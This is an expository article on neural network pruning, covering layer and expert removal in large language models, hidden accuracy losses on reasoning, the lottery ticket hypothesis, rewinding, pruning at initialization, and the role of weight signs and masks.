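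When half the weights are removed, retraining may be able to recover the lost performance. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that *AST* and *CAST*, two methods that train the model while pruning it, produce lossless versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with two of every four weights kept. A model that regains its score this way has learned to work without the deleted weights, but it may have used them before. The lottery ticket experiments address the separate question of whether the pruned network could also have learned the task from the beginning.

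### Whole layers and whole experts

Scattered zeros reduce the storage a model needs but do not necessarily make it faster, because chips are built to multiply complete blocks of numbers. Even with the regular two-of-four pattern, Wang and colleagues found that existing software generated text at only about 86% of the unpruned model's speed. They had to write their own software to gain up to 48% in speed. Deleting an entire layer saves time on any hardware, but it also removes the useful weights in that layer.

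In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted a quarter of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One of their methods removes the layers whose output is most similar to their input, on the theory that such layers do little. They then trained the pruned model on answers the full model had written. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original score on classification benchmarks, where a model only has to rank given answers, but 63% on tasks where it has to write the answer.

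More targeted training did not fully restore accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 79.3% to 0.9% after pruning. Training all its remaining weights on worked solutions to similar problems brought it back to 51.5% at best. Some of the loss is in basic arithmetic. On questions such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the answer is a single digit, average accuracy across three models fell from 72.5% to 29% and recovered to 51.1%. One pruned model wrote a fluent, correctly organized solution to a word problem but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192.

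Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a public version of Llama-3.1-8B that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens with the full model as teacher. It still had large deficits in simple arithmetic and scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's score. This is weaker evidence than their own experiments because the public version did not go through the final training stages, and its developers reported better results after those stages.

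Many recent models contain another kind of removable unit. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feedforward networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has 384 selectable experts per layer and uses eight at a time. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) deleted half of the 384 without retraining. They scored each expert by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, averaged over only the tokens the router sent to it.

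The pruned Kimi K2 was almost as good at coding as the original, averaging 62.4% against 63.1%, and it repaired slightly more real software bugs. But its score fell from 78.0% to 64.3% on multiple-choice questions and from 35.5% to 16.4% on tool use over several turns. The calibration data for the large models included programming exercises and records of software repairs, which probably explains much of this difference. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on general web text instead, coding accuracy fell sharply, to zero for some of the pruned models.

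Later work on practical tasks found larger losses. *Prune, Don't Merge* applied the same method to Qwen3-30B and tested the pruned model on production jobs in several languages, such as writing email templates. It reports that the model kept 93.6% of its score on writing tasks with a quarter of its experts removed, but only 70.3% with half removed. In Lasby and colleagues' own coding tests, the same model kept 97% with half its experts removed.

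### What an average score hides

Overall accuracy can stay almost constant while a network gets much worse on a particular kind of input. If one kind of image makes up 1% of a test set and accuracy on it falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 percentage points.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compared the predictions of pruned and unpruned image classifiers and collected the images on which they disagreed most. These images were harder than average for both people and networks to classify. Pruning mainly reduced accuracy on rare kinds of image, and it made the classifiers more sensitive to image corruption. A weight that matters only for unusual inputs has little effect on the average loss, so a method that scores weights by that effect will tend to delete it.

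In language models, the corresponding hidden loss is often in reasoning rather than knowledge, as in the UniComp study, but this depends on which part of the model the engineer removes. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from several families of models and found that the early layers mattered most for predicting text and retrieving information, while the middle and late layers were essential for reasoning and writing answers. An engineer who judges the removal by how well the model still predicts text would therefore conclude that the late layers are expendable.

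Task difficulty and answer length may each account for part of the difference. A multiple-choice question requires only one correct ranking, whereas a written solution requires every step to be right. If pruning lowered the reliability of a single step from 99% to 95%, accuracy on a one-step task would drop only slightly, but the chance of completing 20 steps without an error would fall from 82% to 36%. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Shrestha and colleagues' models also lost accuracy on arithmetic questions with one-digit answers.

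### A guarantee for wide networks

El Cheairi and colleagues prove that a fixed share of the weights in a sufficiently wide network can always be removed with little loss in performance. A simplified version of the argument for a single layer shows why width helps.

Let the layer have n inputs and k outputs. Suppose that the squares of the inputs add up to at most 1 and that no weight is larger than c/√n, so the weights get smaller as the layer gets wider. Now keep each weight with probability p, dividing it by p if it stays, and set it to zero otherwise. With p = 0.3, a weight of 0.6 becomes 2 in three cases out of ten and 0 in the other seven, so its average is still 0.6. Some of the resulting errors are positive and others negative, and they partly cancel in the sum. The squared error in the layer's output, averaged over the random choices, is at most

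(k ÷ n) × c² × (1 − p) ÷ p

For 10,000 inputs, 10 outputs, c = 1 and p = 0.3, this is about 0.0023, and doubling the number of inputs halves it. Opinion polls rely on the same principle, that a random sample, scaled up, gives nearly the same total as the whole population.

The actual proof covers networks with many layers. The procedure of El Cheairi and colleagues repeatedly picks the weight whose random replacement would change the loss least on average, rather than choosing weights at random. Because the replacement has the same average as the original weight, the slope term in the loss formula cancels and only the curvature term remains. The procedure therefore needs no retraining and, unlike Optimal Brain Damage, does not assume that the loss is at a minimum. They show that for any share p and any error tolerance, there is a pruned network that meets the tolerance and keeps roughly that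 share of the weights in the affected layers, provided these layers are wide enough and have suitable proportions, such as far more inputs than outputs. They prove similar results for deleting whole neurons and for the filters of convolutional networks. The closest earlier analysis covered only cases where the share of the network removed shrinks toward zero as the network grows.

The theorem does not give the width that a real network would need. Its error bound also grows quickly with depth, because each layer multiplies the bound by the square of the most that any layer can stretch its input. El Cheairi and colleagues measured this stretch at about 5.5 in TinyBERT, a small language model, which gives a factor of 30 per layer and about 28,000 for three layers. The theorem does not cover attention layers, and it bounds only the average error, so a pruned network could still be badly wrong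 on a rare input. In small networks trained on house prices and handwritten digits, with 37% of the weights kept in the pruned layer, the error did fall as width increased.

The theorem does not depend on how the network got its weights. It can explain why a wide network is compressible after training, but it does not show whether training needed the width.

### Unused or only little used?

Some weights in a trained network have no effect on its output, such as those of a neuron that outputs zero for every input. If most of the weights that pruning removes were like this, any method that found them would work about equally well.

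How much performance is lost depends heavily on the pruning method. With the same share of feedforward weights removed, Qwen3-32B averaged 60.3 under SparseGPT, which adjusts the surviving weights, and 19.0 under Wanda, which doesn't. The two methods also choose somewhat different weights to remove, but Lee and colleagues ran another comparison that better isolates the effect of the adjustment. They selected neurons to keep whole and moved them to the end of the weight table, where SparseGPT could still use them to compensate for earlier deletions. The model averaged 70.8, compared with 28.5 when the same neurons stayed in their original places. Since compensation made such a difference, most of the deleted weights must have been contributing something.

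Experts that the router rarely selects can still be important. When Lasby and colleagues deleted the least often selected half of Kimi K2's experts, the model's coding average fell from 63.1% to 5.6%, and it no longer repaired any of the software bugs. Deleting the experts that contributed least when selected lowered the average by less than one point.

How much of a network can be removed also depends on how it was trained. Pan and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits while randomly switching off some of the neurons at each step, a common technique called dropout. They then switched off random neurons in the finished networks too. With 10% dropout in training, networks trained on more images still did better with up to about 60% of their neurons switched off. When more neurons than that were switched off, training on more images increased the loss, the measure of the network's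 error. Additional data may leave fewer neurons to spare, or it may make the networks' predictions more confident, which could increase the loss because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With dropout above roughly 25%, the networks still benefited from more data with 70% of their neurons switched off.

The removed weights were therefore mostly in use, but each either contributed little on the tested inputs or did something that other weights could do after an adjustment. Some of this overlap comes from duplicate and backup components. A pruned network with the same average score as the original usually computes a slightly different function, so the share of weights an engineer can delete does not directly measure how many were surplus.

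## Can the pruned network be trained from the start?

Lightly pruned networks can often learn their task from new random weights. Heavily pruned networks usually can't, unless their weights begin with the values they had at or shortly after the start of the full network's training. But researchers generally have to train the full network first to find out which weights to keep.

Before 2018, engineers expected a pruned network to do worse if they trained it from scratch. Song Han and colleagues had reported that gradient descent found a good solution when they trained the whole network, but not when they gave the pruned layers new random weights and retrained them. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin saw the same problem in randomly chosen subnetworks, which learned more slowly and became less accurate the smaller they were. But they also found equally small subnetworks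 that learned as well as the full network.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Suppose the full network starts from random weights θ₀. Its validation loss, the loss on examples held back from training, is lowest at step j, when its test accuracy is a. Now take a mask m and start again from m ⊙ θ₀, the product of each starting weight and its entry in the mask. The removed weights stay at zero throughout. The validation loss of this subnetwork is lowest at step j′, with a test accuracy of a′. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, there is a mask for which

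j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a

and which keeps only a small share of the weights. In other words, the subnetwork learns at least as fast as the full network and becomes at least as accurate.

Frankle and Carbin also made a bolder, untested conjecture that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights. Large networks would then be easier to train because they contain more subnetworks that might be well initialized. Springer and Kenyon's explanation of their Game of Life results depends on this idea.

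The hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false. Every large network might contain a subnetwork that could learn the task alone, while the full network learns differently, using most of its weights. Finding a winning ticket shows that the subnetwork was sufficient for learning, but not that the full network relied on it.

### Finding a winning ticket

Frankle and Carbin searched for tickets with a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

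1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Return the surviving weights to their saved values and go back to step 2.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining parameters, so the share left after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ. That is 64% after two rounds, 51% after three, 21% after seven and about 3.5% after fifteen.

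They first applied this to LeNet, a small network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. The subnetworks learned faster with each round until 21% of the weights were left. At that size, the lowest validation loss came 38% earlier than in the full network. Further pruning slowed learning again, but with 13.5% of the weights left, test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. With 3.6% left, which is fewer than 10,000 weights, the subnetwork matched the full network's learning speed and accuracy.

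To check whether the starting weights mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random weights. With 21% of the weights left, these subnetworks took 2.51 times as long as the winning tickets to reach their lowest validation loss, and they were half a percentage point less accurate. Their accuracy began to drop below the full network's at this size, whereas the winning tickets' accuracy held until only 2.9% were left. The mask alone was therefore not enough to match the winning tickets. It is still unclear how much of a ticket's success comes from its mask and how much from its weights (*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, 2026).

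The effect was larger in three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The best tickets reached their lowest validation loss 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and were over three percentage points more accurate. All three networks stayed above their original accuracy as long as more than 2% of the weights remained. But in two of them, lightly pruned subnetworks with new random weights also improved at first, so the mask alone may be enough when pruning is light.

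Tickets train quickly, but this has little practical use because finding them takes so long. Finding the LeNet ticket with 21% of the weights takes seven complete training runs before it can be trained itself.

### Larger networks and rewinding

The procedure failed on larger networks under their usual training settings. At the standard learning rate of 0.1, the subnetworks of VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, did no better with their original weights than with new random ones. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original weights helped again. The subnetworks' accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full network's with as few as 3.5% of the weights remaining, but did not match it.

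Frankle and Carbin partly solved this problem with warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero. With 10,000 steps of warmup to 0.1, they found winning tickets in VGG-19 with as little as 1.5% of the weights. For ResNet-20, a smaller deep network, warmup worked only up to a learning rate of 0.03.

Warmup helped, which suggested that the problem lay in the first steps of training. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a small subnetwork is especially sensitive to noise early on. The noise comes from the random batches of examples, which push the weights in slightly different directions at each step. A high learning rate makes these pushes larger, and a subnetwork has fewer surplus weights to help it recover from a bad one.

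If so, the subnetwork should do better when it skips this early phase. Frankle and colleagues changed the procedure to save the weights after k steps of training instead of at the start. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to these values, which is called rewinding. In VGG-19, rewinding to step 100 out of about 112,000 was enough to find subnetworks that outperformed the full network without warmup. ResNet-20 needed rewinding to step 500 out of 30,000.

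Rewinding also worked on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, kept its full accuracy with only 30% of its weights when the procedure rewound those weights to their values 4.4% of the way through training.

The revised hypothesis is that some small subnetwork can match the full network's accuracy if it starts from the full network's weights at some early step k and trains for the remaining steps. This claim is weaker than the original because the subnetwork no longer learns from random weights. The full network, with all its surplus parameters, has to train for the first k steps.

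### Linear mode connectivity

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for a way to tell when a network is past its sensitive phase. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same data in different random orders. They then compared the two sets of final weights, θ_A and θ_B, by testing networks on the straight line between them:

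θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

At α = 1 this is the first trained network, at α = 0 the second, and at α = 0.5 every weight is the average of its two final values. They measured the error at 30 points along the line and calculated

barrier = highest error on the line − average error of the two trained networks

If the two networks have errors of 8% and 9% and the highest error on the line is 9.5%, the barrier is one percentage point. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero, meaning that a straight path of low loss joins them. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable if the barrier between its two copies was below two percentage points.

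When Frankle and colleagues copied the networks at the start of training, only LeNet was stable. For the larger networks, both copies learned the task, but the error in the middle of the line between them rose to the level of random guessing. This barrier shrank and eventually disappeared when the copies were made later. The shorter training time after the split does not explain the change, because the barriers for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, a relative of VGG-19, were the same when the copies were given a complete training run after the split.

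They then ran the same test on heavily pruned subnetworks, with the following results.

| Network | Length of training | Full network stable from | Pruned subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 63,000 steps | step 2,000 | step 500 |
| VGG-16 | 63,000 steps | step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 90 epochs | epoch 18 | epoch 5 |
| Inception-v3 | 171 epochs | epoch 28 | epoch 6 |

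In all four cases, the subnetworks became stable and began to match the full network's accuracy at about the same rewinding point. LeNet's tickets were stable from the start, which is consistent with their success without rewinding. The tickets that needed a low learning rate or warmup were also stable from the start.

Stability alone doesn't make a subnetwork succeed, though. Random subnetworks of LeNet were nearly stable and still did worse than the full network. The timing of stability and success also coincided only under fairly heavy pruning, when ResNet-20 kept about half or less of its weights and VGG-16 kept 7% or less. Instability and failure went together in these heavily pruned networks, but both could have a common cause.

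Whether the choice of subnetwork mattered depended on the share of weights kept. With more than 80% of ResNet-20's weights, even a random subnetwork matched the full network. Between 80% and 13.4%, only subnetworks from iterative magnitude pruning did, and below 13.4% neither kind did. For VGG-16, the corresponding thresholds were 16.8% and 1.2%. At 20% of the weights, a test on VGG-16 would therefore suggest that a pruned network can learn without a special choice of weights, while a test on ResNet-20 would suggest the opposite.

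### Do the original weights matter?

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, argued that the usual sequence of training a large network, pruning it and retraining what remains is often unnecessary. They took the architecture that pruning had produced and trained it from new random weights. When pruning had removed whole filters or larger units, the network trained this way was usually as accurate as the conventionally pruned one, and often more accurate.

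For example, ResNet-34 had an accuracy of 73.3% on ImageNet, and a smaller version made by filter pruning and retraining reached 72.6%. The same small architecture reached 72.8% when trained from random weights, and 73.0% when trained for longer. Liu and colleagues thought that earlier comparisons had put small networks at a disadvantage through poorly chosen settings or too little training. A small network needs less computation per epoch, so they trained it for more epochs.

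The type of pruning explains much of the difference from Frankle and Carbin's results. If an engineer removes half the filters in every layer, the result is the same narrower architecture whichever filters go, so nobody has to train the wide network to find it. Scattered pruning produces a specific pattern of connections. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 40% of the convolutional weights kept, retraining those weights from their trained values gave 76.1% accuracy, practically the same as the full network. Training the same pattern from random weights gave 73.7%, or 74.9% with longer training.

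Liu and colleagues also tested winning tickets directly. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 after scattered pruning in a single round.

| Network and learning rate | Share kept | Full network | Original starting weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 0.1 | 20% | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| VGG-16, 0.1 | 5% | 93.8 | 93.2 | 93.1 |
| VGG-16, 0.01 | 20% | 92.7 | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| VGG-16, 0.01 | 5% | 92.7 | 92.6 | 91.8 |
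| ResNet-50, 0.1 | 20% | 93.5 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| ResNet-50, 0.1 | 5% | 93.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| ResNet-50, 0.01 | 20% | 91.1 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| ResNet-50, 0.01 | 5% | 91.1 | 87.8 | 87.2 |

At the low learning rate, the original weights add 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. At the high rate they add almost nothing, but every pruned network in the table does better at the high rate than at the low one. Liu and colleagues suggested that trained weights stay close to their starting values when the learning rate is low, which would make those values more useful.

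The two groups' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. Frankle and Carbin had also found that the original weights gave no advantage at a learning rate of 0.1. They confirmed that VGG-19 could lose 80% of its weights and still learn from new random ones, but the starting weights mattered when more were removed. The rewinding experiments showed that weights from slightly after the start of training do help at high learning rates. The table does not show that random weights are sufficient in general, because the pruned ResNet-50 at the high learning rate was at least 1.7 points below the full network with either kind of starting weights.

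Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, showed that too little training can also produce apparent winning tickets. They trained ResNet-20 at a learning rate of 0.005. After 78 epochs, the full network had 88.0% accuracy and the ticket 87.1%, close enough to count as a match in the original experiment. After 160 epochs, the full network reached 89.6% but the ticket only 87.4%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.3%.

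Ma and colleagues then proposed a stricter definition. A winning ticket must match the full network trained with its best settings, and it must clearly beat both the same mask with new random weights and an ordinary narrow network with the same number of weights. No existing method found a ticket that met all these conditions. They treated rewinding as a separate technique, so this result applies only to tickets that start from the initial random weights.

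Later work also disputed Liu and colleagues' claim that pruned networks do as well when trained from scratch. That team had retrained the surviving weights at a very low learning rate, as was common. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) found that with a better learning rate for retraining, pruned networks beat small ones trained from scratch, even when pruning removed whole filters. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found that keeping the trained weights was generally better, with a clear advantage on ImageNet.

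A very small network trained from scratch can also fall short of the full network. Liu and colleagues removed 80% of the filters from a 56-layer network with an accuracy of 93.7%. Trained from random weights, the smaller network reached 88.3%, or 88.7% with longer training. That was far better than the 74.7% it reached with weights inherited from the full network, but still five points below the full network's accuracy. These accuracies alone don't show whether the smaller network could not represent a better solution or training failed to find one.

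### Pruning before training

If someone could identify a winning ticket in an untrained network, nobody would need to train the surplus weights. Several methods try to find one by scoring the weights before training. SNIP estimates how much removing each weight would change the loss by multiplying the weight by the slope of the loss, then keeps the weights with the largest results. GraSP uses curvature to keep the weights that should help the loss fall quickly. SynFlow uses no data and favors weights on strong paths from input to output. The simplest method keeps the weights with the largest random initial values.

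*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared all four with pruning the smallest weights after training. The table shows the smallest share of weights each approach could keep and still match the full network.

| Network and data | Best method before training | Pruning by size after training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 41% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet | 10.7% | 3.5% |
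| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | no better than random pruning | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | no better than random pruning | 32.8% |

The ResNet-18 result shows that a network can sometimes lose nearly 90% of its weights before training without becoming less accurate. But Frankle and colleagues found that these methods do not identify particular weights worth keeping. They shuffled each mask at random within its layers, so if SNIP had kept 30% of one layer and 5% of another, the shuffled version kept a random 30% and a random 5%. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. It also stayed the same when they drew new random initial weights. Both changes reduce accuracy when the mask comes from a trained network.

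These methods therefore contributed only the share of weights to keep in each layer. Keeping the weights that GraSP rated worst worked as well as keeping those it rated best. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, offered the partial explanation that shuffling the masks or drawing new weights does not much change the overall distribution of the surviving weights.

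All of these methods except GraSP improved when Frankle and colleagues applied them later in training, and by then shuffling their masks lowered accuracy. But the improvement was slow. In ResNet-20, a mask taken from the fully trained network worked well with the weights from step 1,000, while pruning by weight size during training did not do as well until step 25,000. A good subnetwork therefore existed by step 1,000, but pruning by weight size could not yet identify it.

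### Faster searches

Iterative magnitude pruning is still the main way to find winning tickets, according to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026). Researchers trying to improve it have focused on reducing the amount of training it requires. Ma and colleagues calculated that removing about 90% of the weights takes eleven rounds, or 1,760 epochs if each round takes 160.

*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) attributes the failure of earlier shortcuts to scoring each weight separately, because the value of one weight depends on which others remain. Concrete Ticket Search chooses the whole mask at once. It trains the full network briefly, freezes the weights and assigns each one a probability of being kept. It then repeatedly uses these probabilities to draw a soft mask, whose entries lie between 0 and 1 but are mostly close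 to 0 or 1. Because the mask is soft, gradient descent can adjust the probabilities to bring the masked network's outputs closer to the full network's, while a second term in the loss holds down the number of weights kept. Finally, it keeps the weights with the highest probabilities and resumes training.

The resulting subnetworks passed the sanity checks because shuffling the mask or inverting the choice of weights reduced their accuracy. Arora and Teuscher compared them with tickets from iterative pruning with rewinding. The times include the search and the final training.

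| Network | Share kept | Full network | Concrete Ticket Search | Pruning with rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 1.8% | 92.1 | 81.7 (7.9 minutes) | 83.5 (78.7 minutes) |
| ResNet-20 | 0.7% | 92.1 | 74.0 (7.9 minutes) | 68.3 (95.2 minutes) |
| ResNet-20 | 0.3% | 92.1 | 58.8 (7.9 minutes) | 55.7 (108.3 minutes) |
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 74.8 | 66.3 (20.7 hours) | 71.3 (35.2 hours) |

The search is much faster, and at extreme levels of pruning it also finds more accurate subnetworks. But none of the subnetworks in the table matches the accuracy of its full network, so none is a winning ticket by the original definition. At the milder levels where rewinding finds subnetworks that lose no accuracy, Arora and Teuscher could not match those results.

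Their method also needs the surplus parameters during training. Before the search, the full ResNet-20 trained for 7.5 of 160 epochs, and the full ResNet-50 for 18 of 90. The search then covered every weight and used the full network's outputs as a guide. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) instead proposes deleting small weights gradually during a single training run. This avoids repeated training cycles, but the network still starts at full size.

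Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) that winning tickets probably exist in a wide range of networks, but that years of work have not produced a practical way to use them. They also doubt that current hardware could use scattered zero weights to train networks much faster. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classification, as Arora and Teuscher note, so it is unclear how far it applies to language models. Jonathan Frankle himself said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should research lottery tickets, although he still saw lessons in the original paper for how to do science.

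## What does a subnetwork that can be retrained inherit from the full network?

A winning ticket inherits a mask and a set of early weights from the full network. The mask comes from the fully trained network, and in larger networks the weights come from a little way into training. The signs of those weights seem to matter most. Together, the mask and the signs lead the subnetwork to a solution much like the one the full network found.

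### The signs of the weights

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, tested which property of the starting weights matters for training a ticket. They took four small image classifiers of the kind Frankle and Carbin had used and kept the masks from iterative pruning. They then gave the surviving weights new random values, shuffled the old values within each layer, or set every weight in a layer to the same absolute value. With random signs, none of these versions trained as well as the original ticket. All three improved when each weight kept its original sign, and the version with equal absolute values matched the ticket. For example, three weights in a layer that start at 0.03, −0.11 and 0.07 can start at 0.08, −0.08 and 0.08 instead with little loss in performance.

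Zhou and colleagues concluded that gradient descent easily changes a weight's size but has trouble moving it through zero. The two-neuron network that got stuck had this problem, because one of its output weights started with the wrong sign.

The original signs were random, so they contained no information about the task. The mask did contain information about it, because pruning keeps the weights that end up large, and a weight that starts with the wrong sign is less likely to end up large. The mask therefore tends to keep weights that happened to start with a suitable sign.

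The mask also contains rough information about the trained values of the weights it removes. Zhou and colleagues found that subnetworks usually did worse when the removed weights were frozen at their random starting values instead of at zero. They suspected that training had been moving most of these weights toward zero, so setting them to zero moved them further in the same direction. To test this, they set a removed weight to zero only if it had moved toward zero during training, and otherwise froze it at its starting value. These networks did as well as ordinary tickets under light pruning and better under heavy pruning.

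In a larger network, the signs at the start are much less useful. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, studied ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 10% of its weights kept. They used three methods that prune during training. AC/DC alternates between training all the weights and training a pruned subset. RiGL trains a sparse network but uses the slopes of missing weights to decide which to bring back. STR removes weights below a threshold that training adjusts. Gadhikar and colleagues took the final mask from each method and trained it again from different starting weights, with these accuracies:

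| Starting weights | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (result of the original method) | 74.68 | 73.75 | 73.65 |
| Final signs, random sizes | 74.88 | 73.74 | 73.77 |
| Signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 73.97 | 73.32 | 71.70 |
| Final sizes, random signs | 70.94 | 72.40 | 68.35 |
| Random signs and sizes | 70.60 | 71.89 | 68.38 |

The learned signs recovered each method's full accuracy, while the learned sizes added at most half a percentage point to the accuracy of a random start. Without the signs, the learned masks did no better than a random mask.

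An earlier experiment seemed to contradict this. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle, David Schwab and Ari Morcos found that a ticket given only the learned signs performed worse than one given the sizes too. In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) traced the problem to normalization layers, which rescale the outputs of neurons using a trainable scale and shift. The scale starts at 1 and almost always stays positive, and the shift starts at 0, so their signs contain almost no information. When Oh and colleagues copied the trained normalization values along with the mask and signs, networks with otherwise random weights matched the original subnetwork on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

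They then looked for masks that would work without these values. Their method trains the network with a random mixture of the current and initial normalization values at every step, so it learns to work with either. With 27% of ResNet-50's weights kept, the resulting subnetwork reached 74.5% on ImageNet, and a randomly initialized network given only its mask and signs reached 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for the full network. With 14% kept, the randomly initialized network still did as well as the subnetwork, but both were about 1.6 points below the full network. When Oh and colleagues used masks and signs from ordinary iterative pruning, the randomly initialized networks lost 1.9 points with 27% kept and 2.6 points with 14%. Gadhikar and colleagues saw no such loss on the same architecture and data, possibly because the two groups chose their masks by different methods.

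If signs are what a sparse network lacks, a better training method might find them without the full network. Gadhikar and colleagues tried this with a method called Sign-In, which replaces every surviving weight θ with the product of two trainable numbers, m × w. For very small steps, the weight then changes at the rate

−√(θ² + β) × slope

where β = m² − w². If β is zero, the weight slows to a stop as it approaches zero and can't change sign. If β is positive, the weight can pass through. Random noise and weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights toward zero, both shrink β during training, so Sign-In resets it at intervals without changing θ.

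Sign-In trains two numbers for each weight and merges them into one at the end, so even this method uses surplus parameters. It made sparse training from scratch more accurate, but the results were still worse than those of methods that begin with the full network. Gadhikar and colleagues also prove that no such rewriting of the weights can replace the way dense training corrects signs.

### The region of solutions

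The second thing a subnetwork might inherit is a location in the space of possible weight settings. A basin is a region of this space where gradient descent reaches much the same solution from any starting point. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) asked whether a ticket starts in the basin of the pruned network it came from.

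They first ruled out the possibility that tickets are simply easier to train. The squared length of the gradient estimates how much the next step will reduce the loss. It is very small at the start of training in sparse networks with random weights, and it was also small in tickets.

However, a ticket starts closer to the pruned solution than a network with the same mask and new random weights. In a LeNet with 5% of its weights kept, the average starting distance was 13.6 for tickets and 17.5 for the randomly initialized networks. After training, the tickets were more than three times as close as those networks. In ResNet-50, with 20% of the weights kept and rewinding to step 2,000, they were more than five times as close. The loss stayed low along the straight line between a trained ticket and the pruned solution, but a barrier of higher loss separated the pruned solution from networks trained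 from random weights.

Evci and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions. For ResNet-50, the table shows the share of test images on which each kind of network disagreed with the pruned solution, and the accuracy they got by combining the predictions of five networks.

| Network | Accuracy | Disagreement with pruned solution | Five combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 75.7 | 9.4% | 76.3 |
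| Same mask, random weights | 71.2 | 20.3% | 74.1 |
| Networks pruned independently | 75.7 | 16.2% | 77.8 |

The networks trained from random weights make more mistakes, which alone makes them disagree more. The independently pruned networks are a fairer comparison because they are as accurate as the tickets, but they still disagree with the pruned solution far more often than the tickets do. Combining networks helps when they make different mistakes, but combining five tickets gained only half a point. Evci and colleagues conclude that a ticket relearns the solution it came from. This is less surprising for ResNet-50 than for LeNet, because rewinding starts the ticket from weights that the full network had already trained for about six epochs.

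Because the removed weights stay at zero, a mask restricts training to a flat slice through the space of all weight settings. According to Mansheej Paul and colleagues (2022), a winning ticket's mask helps because the slice it encodes contains low-error solutions. They found that in iterative pruning, a straight line of low error connects each round's solution to the previous round's. The procedure works as long as these connections hold, because each mask then encodes the location of a good region for the next round.

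Paul and colleagues did not find a direct connection between the ticket's solution and that of the unpruned network. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, attribute this to the effect of averaging the two networks' weights. Neurons' outputs vary less across inputs in the averaged network than in either original, which raises the error even if both originals lie in the same basin. After correcting for this, they found only a small error barrier between the full network and tickets with as little as 10% of the weights. A ticket can therefore end up in the same region as the full network, not just the same region as the last pruned network.

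### Moving a mask to new weights

If a mask describes a region, it should fail on a network that training moves toward a different region. But two networks can seem to be in different regions only because their neurons are in a different order. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, reorders the weights but doesn't change the function the network computes. If neuron 5 detects edges in one network and neuron 12 does so in another, a mask from the first network will keep the wrong connections in the second.

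Adnan and colleagues tested whether this is why masks don't transfer. They trained two full networks, A and B, from different random weights, and pruned A to get a mask. They then paired the neurons in each layer of A with those in B whose outputs were most similar on the training data, and rearranged the mask accordingly. Finally, they rewound B to an early epoch, applied the mask and trained the remaining weights. These are the accuracies with 10% of the weights kept and rewinding to epoch 25:

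| Network and data | Mask on A | Same mask on B | Rearranged mask on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 82.1 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.7 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

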